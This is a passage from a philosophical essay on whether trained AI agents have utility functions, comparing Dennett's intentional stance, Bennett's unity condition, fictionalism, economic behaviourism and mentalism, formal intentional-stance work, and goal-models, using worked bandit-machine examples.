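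Dennett thinks the worry about whether the computer *really* has beliefs and desires is misplaced. He claims only that ascribing them lets us predict its moves, and the predictions stay the same if we call the beliefs and desires something else. Adopting the intentional stance is a practical decision, and a repairman may reasonably prefer the physical stance toward the same machine.

Dennett expects the intentional stance to be useful when a system is probably well designed for its ends and the other stances are impractical. For example, visitors to a distant planet could predict its creatures' behavior from what they need, provided that natural selection had shaped them. A meta-learned agent also meets these conditions, because the outer loop selected its weights for high return and nobody can follow millions of weights by hand. But there is much less reason to assume good design on tasks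 outside the training class, as the agent that ran past the coin showed.

The intentional stance alone doesn't explain why a utility function that has predicted an agent's behavior so far should also predict it in new situations. Defenders of the stance can require a good utility function to do both, but finding one requires knowing something about the network or its training. The stance was attractive partly because it seemed not to require this knowledge.

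In the 1971 paper, something is an intentional system only relative to a strategy someone uses to predict it. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, makes the view more realist by treating beliefs and desires as patterns in behaviour. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image* (2025) describes his criterion for a pattern as compressibility. For example, if we already know the rewards, recording 1,000 pulls on the bandit takes 1,000 bits, one per pull. If a 200-bit statement of the agent's beliefs and utility correctly predicts 95 per cent of the pulls, listing the exceptions takes about 290 more bits, so the whole record fits into about 490. The record can be compressed this way whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

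Dennett imagined Martians who could predict human beings from physics alone, as easily as we predict a thermostat. They would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, but he thinks they would miss a pattern that is really there. He also accepts that two different attributions might predict a person equally well, and that no deeper fact would then decide between them. Some critics find this too weak to count as realism.

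We may also predict behaviour well while ascribing the goal to the wrong thing. Suppose a steel ball always rolls around obstacles to the same corner of a table because somebody is moving a magnet underneath. Assuming that the ball wants to reach the corner predicts its path well, but the goal belongs to the person with the magnet. Similarly, while an expert bot was present, ascribing to the agent a utility for visiting the coloured spheres in the right order predicted its path, but only the bot had the correct order. Removing the magnet or replacing the bot exposes the mistake, so a defender of patterns needs to say which situations an ascription has to cover.

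Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a stricter test, the *unity condition*. We may explain an animal's behaviour by what it wants and thinks only if this unites cases that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. That description covers every case, and "it wants food" adds nothing. But if the animal gets food by many different movements in response to many different signs, the cases may have only one thing in common, that the animal could do something to get food. We then need the idea of getting food to describe its behaviour.

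The thermostat fails this test. So does an agent that plays the simplest bandit by repeating its last action after a reward of 1 and switching after a reward of 0. DeepMind's AdA has a much better claim to pass, because it combined different objects using different movements, and its successes had in common that they achieved the stated goal.

Bennett allows for mistakes by asking what a movement would have achieved in similar environments where success was possible. By this standard, the Bayesian agent that kept losing on the alternating machine could still count as wanting reward, because each of its pulls was the better choice on a swapping machine with the same history. Bennett treats the justification as a matter of degree. He also advises Dennett to drop the word "stance" because it makes Dennett sound like less of a realist than he is.

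### Useful without being true

Instrumentalists treat a utility function as a tool for prediction, whether or not it corresponds to anything in the agent. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage compared people who choose between risks to an expert billiard player. We can predict his shots by supposing that he calculates the paths of the balls with the correct formulas, even if he knows no mathematics. This view is attractive because it lets an observer use the return to predict a network's choices without making unverified claims about its internals.

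Fictionalists go further and hold that the ascription is not literally true. In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025), Fisher takes this view of claims that AI systems are moral agents. He puts "according to the fiction" before statements about them. According to the fiction, an AI agent may be responsible for a harmful decision, although in reality it is not a moral agent. He thinks the fiction is useful because it can make clear who or what has to answer for the harm. Fisher doesn't discuss utility functions, but the same approach can apply to them. According to the fiction that the rule wants tokens, it should leave the left arm after three failures, and it does in fact leave.

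A realist will ask why a utility function predicts choices nobody has seen if the agent doesn't really have one. For a trained agent, the explanation is that the outer loop selects for agents that act as if they were maximizing that function, even if they have no utility function inside. Because this selection happens only on the training tasks, the function can fail to predict choices on tasks outside that class.

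The comparison with storytelling is less convincing. In Fisher's account, the developers are the storytellers, so they can decide who is responsible according to the fiction. But their say-so doesn't determine when a network switches arms, so an ascribed utility is closer to a scientific model, which can turn out to be wrong.

The planner is also a problem for fictionalism. Calling a utility function a fiction requires some idea of what a real one would be. If we use the realist's definition, the planner has a real utility function, because it multiplies probabilities by values and acts on the result. Fictionalism is more plausible as a claim about particular agents, such as the rule, than about all agents.

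### The same dispute in economics

Philosophers and economists disagree about human utility functions as well as preferences. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2016) distinguishes the mentalistic interpretation, typical of philosophers, which treats utilities as psychologically real, from the behaviouristic interpretation, typical of economists, which treats them only as representations of an agent's preferences.

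The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a radical version of behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". They held that economic models should describe and predict choices and leave the psychological causes to others. One advantage is that discoveries about the brain can't refute a summary of choices.

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences and beliefs are real. They compare them to electrons and electromagnetic fields, which scientists accept as real although nobody observes them directly. The comparison suits a frozen network in one respect, because researchers can test a claim about its hidden causes by editing them. But on this view, the claim that a particular network has a utility function could be false, as it is for the rule if having a utility function requires a separate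 part that stores values.

An agent's preferences could also be real without a separate component that represents them. Preferences can be understood as dispositions to choose, which quite different mechanisms may produce. Suppose three committee members rank three plans as ABC, BCA and CAB. By majority vote, the committee prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The committee really is disposed to choose in a circle, even though no member has circular preferences. On this view, the planner and the rule both prefer the arm that is more likely to give a reward, although only the planner calculates a score.

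Okasha argues that the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing what agents do, but that we still need the behaviouristic one to say how they ought to choose. The planner that averages square roots illustrates why the two aims can require different interpretations. Its preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and the utilities that their theorem guarantees are 0, 1 and 2. The theorem gives no reason why the planner should maximise the average of the numbers it stores, even if those numbers measure something psychologically real. Predicting what a frozen agent will do is a descriptive task, so Okasha's argument favours looking for the causes of its choices.

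### One machine, several readings

Even if we knew everything a machine would do, more than one account of what it believes and wants would be consistent with its behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat this problem mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. An observer imagines an environment that sends the machine observations and has a success signal, which the machine needn't be able to see. The observer may ascribe this environment to the machine if the machine's policy maximises the probability of at least one success there. The imagined environment represents both the machine's beliefs and its goal, and it may be nothing like the machine's real surroundings.

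One of their examples has two steps. On the first step, there is a 0.9 probability that the machine succeeds and enters place X. Otherwise it fails and enters place Y. The machine can't tell the two places apart. On the second step, action A brings success in X and action B brings success in Y. Choosing A leaves the total probability of at least one success at 0.9, since A helps only where the machine has already succeeded. Choosing B raises it to 1, so an optimal machine chooses B. An observer can describe its state just before that choice in two ways:

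| | Belief about where it is | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | Certainly in Y | A success |
| Second reading | In X with probability 0.9 | A success, but only if it has not had one already |

Both readings predict B. Under the first reading, the machine's belief changes as if it had learned that it failed on the first step, although it received no such signal. McGregor and colleagues call this *value-laden filtering*, and they prove that it always turns one permissible reading into another as the machine gains experience. They also show that the observer can always redefine success so that only the first success counts, and ordinary Bayesian updating then works. Even the way a machine's beliefs change therefore depends partly on how the observer chooses to describe its goal.

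Looking inside a machine doesn't automatically leave only one way to interpret it. In earlier work, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor assigned beliefs to a machine's internal states and required those beliefs to update by Bayes's rule as the states changed. McGregor and colleagues report that the formal conditions for such an interpretation are fairly weak, and that where one exists it is not unique. Biehl and Virgo later extended the approach to machines that pursue goals.

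The agent that reads its last reward from a display can be interpreted in two opposite ways. It may want payouts and take the display to be accurate, or it may want to avoid payouts and take the display to be reversed. The memory state that means "left usually pays" under the first interpretation means "left seldom pays" under the second. Every update and every choice is equally rational under both interpretations.

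This is a serious problem for the claim that every agent has one true utility function, if all we require is that the function fits the agent's behaviour and the agent's beliefs stay consistent. The training history favours the first reading, because the displays were accurate and the outer loop selected for payouts. Dennett would welcome this appeal to history, because he thinks we can identify an animal's beliefs and desires only with help from what evolution selected it to do. Bennett objects that people explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of evolution. If he is right, an agent's training is evidence about its utility function but not part of what it means to have one.

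McGregor and colleagues see the variety of readings as a strength of their approach because it captures the observer's choice in how to apply the stance. But their framework cannot rank the permissible readings. For any deterministic policy, one permissible reading is that the machine believes any deviation from that policy would end all hope of success. McGregor and colleagues doubt that this would ever be a fruitful explanation. The framework therefore formalises Dennett's point that ascriptions are optional, but not his point that some are much more productive than others.

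Limits on memory do exclude some readings. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver passes two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he always leaves he gets 0, and if he never leaves he gets 1. If he drives on with probability 2/3 at each exit, he averages

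$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{4}{3}.$$

McGregor and colleagues show that a machine playing a version of this game optimally cannot be interpreted as an agent whose beliefs change by value-laden filtering. Similarly, a frozen network with too little memory for its task might be the best possible network of its size and still not be interpretable as a reasoner whose beliefs update this way.

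### What a stored number means

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" have different syntax but the same meaning. They argue that rewards are also syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing until we know how the agent combines rewards over time and across possible outcomes. The meaning of the whole system of numbers is a preference over policies, and two systems mean the same thing if they rank the policies alike. The planner that stores 0, 1 and 4 and averages their square roots therefore has a goal with the same meaning as one that stores 0, 1 and 2 and averages them directly.

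The form still matters, partly because some forms can't express certain goals. Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right door that both lead to the other room. We want it to use the same side in both rooms, but we don't mind which. The reward in the second room must then be higher for whichever side the agent used in the first. A reward that depends only on the current room and door can't do this, but one that also depends on the previous door can. A planner that stored values only for the current room and door could therefore never have this goal, whatever numbers researchers wrote into it.

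Two forms with the same meaning can also differ in usefulness. Abel and Ho note that "eat out less" and "cook at home more" call for similar behaviour, but the second is easier to plan from because one only has to think of a dish. In another example, a rat follows one optimal path when it wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and another when it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two paths may take it straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then work out a new path. An agent that has learned only the two paths can't combine the goals.

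The approach partly supports both realists and behaviourists. It holds that preferences over policies determine what a goal means, while the form of the representation determines what an agent can do with it. But it assumes that the agent has a representation to interpret, so it doesn't settle whether the rule's threshold counts as a representation.

### Goals without utilities

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Richard Ngo proposes replacing utility functions altogether with goal-models, which are the same kind of thing as models of the world but represent how the agent wants the world to be. He calls utility functions "global but shallow", because they score every possible world by fairly simple features, and goal-models "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together without being able to score every other cathedral. The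 architect can still work towards that ideal, just as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

This describes skilled work well, and it allows for agents that pursue a goal without ranking everything else. It is less helpful when an agent has to choose between risky options. Ngo thinks it is a mistake to ask whether an architect would prefer some chance of building one cathedral to a different chance of building another. But an architect with two uncertain offers of funding has to choose between them, and von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities from consistent choices of this kind. Ngo himself calls the idea "fairly inchoate".

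A commenter on his essay gives a working example of an agent without a utility function. A *decision transformer* (a different method from the decision-pretrained transformer) learns to predict recorded games. To make it play, one tells it that the player eventually wins and lets it generate the moves it would expect to see. It needs no reward or utility function to choose a move, and it often plays decently. However, it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. Suppose the recorded players chose a risky move 90 per cent of the time and won half of those games, and chose a safe move 10 per cent of the time and won nine in ten of those. The risky move then appears in

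$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 83\%$$

of the games that the players won, so the network chooses it 83 per cent of the time. An observer who ascribed to it a utility for winning would often mispredict its move.

Goal-models draw on theories of the brain as a system for prediction, which Levine sets beside utility maximisation in mathematical form. The agent has a *goal distribution* $g$, which gives a high probability to the observations it would like to receive. For a creature whose goal distribution favours a body temperature of 37 °C, being cold is surprising, so it puts on a coat. The agent picks the policy with the lowest value of

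$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the next observation, $z_t$ is the hidden state of the world, and $I$ measures how much the observation is expected to reveal about that state. The first sum on its own is just expected utility in another notation, with $u = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$ and the sign reversed. The second sum makes a real difference, because it values information even when the agent can't use it.

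Suppose an agent has one pull left on a two-armed machine. The left arm pays half the time. The right arm either always pays or never pays, and the probability that it always pays is 0.45. Let $g$ be 0.8 for a reward and 0.2 for no reward. An agent that maximises the matching utility pulls left, because 0.5 is more than 0.45. The predictive agent prefers the lower score, which is 0.92 for the left arm and $0.99 - 0.69 = 0.30$ for the right, so it pulls right, although it will never use what it learns. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the two theories by giving agents a chance to gain information on their final move.

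### Where the verdicts part

While the board still shows 1 for both colours, the different views give these verdicts on the two agents:

| View | Planner | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Representational realism | Has a utility function | Has none |
| Dennett's real patterns | Has one if ascribing it compresses the record | Same verdict, since the record is the same |
| Bennett's unity condition | Probably doesn't need one, since one formula covers every pull | Same verdict |
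| Instrumentalism | Treat it as having one if that helps | Same verdict |
| Fictionalism | Has one according to the fiction, and perhaps literally | Has one only according to the fiction |
| Behaviouristic economics | Has one that summarises its choices | Has the same one |
| Mentalistic economics | Has one | Has one only if a disposition to choose is enough |
| McGregor and colleagues | Has many permissible readings | Has the same ones |
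| Abel and Ho | Has a goal that it can combine with new information | Same choices, but more like a habit |
| Goal-models | Compares outcomes, so a utility fits | Steers by a threshold, so it needs none |

Some of these differences lead to different predictions. Abel and Ho describe a standard test from psychology, in which experimenters change the value or place of a reward and see whether the animal adjusts. For example, they may move the water in a maze. If a rat with little training stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it has a goal and not just a habit. The board allows the same test on the bandit. Suppose each agent has had a long run of blue tokens from the left arm when the numbers change:

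| Board | Planner leaves the left arm | Rule leaves the left arm |
|---|---|---|
| Blue 1, red 1 | After the third failure | After the third failure |
| Blue 0.5, red 1 | After the second failure | After the third failure |
| Blue 0, red 1 | At once | After the third failure |

When blue tokens lose half their value, the planner should stay on the left only while $b$ is above 0.78. The value of $b$ is 0.89 after one failure and 0.65 after two, so the planner leaves after the second. A realist who had inspected both agents would have predicted this, while an observer with only the training records would have had no reason to expect the two to differ. But Dennett's view allows inspecting the agents, and after the test he can also say that a utility for tokens describes the planner better than it describes the rule.

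The disagreement becomes harder to test if a programmer gives the rule a lookup table with the correct threshold for every pair of numbers the board can show. The rule's choices then match the planner's in all these cases, so the table above no longer distinguishes them. The representational realist would still say that only the planner has a utility function, because the rule looks up a threshold that someone else calculated.

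Even then, the distinction can help predict things other than choices on the familiar machine. If the developers added a third arm with green tokens, they could extend the planner by having it score one more arm, but the rule would need a new table. The agents might also take different amounts of time or make different mistakes when someone disturbs their calculations. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't account for such patterns, because it describes what an agent's behaviour is consistent with, not how the agent processes information.

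The two readings of the display agent describe the same mechanism, and no edit, delay or new environment would make one reading's predictions better than the other's. But someone who wanted to give the agent what it wants would need to provide more payouts under one reading and fewer under the other.
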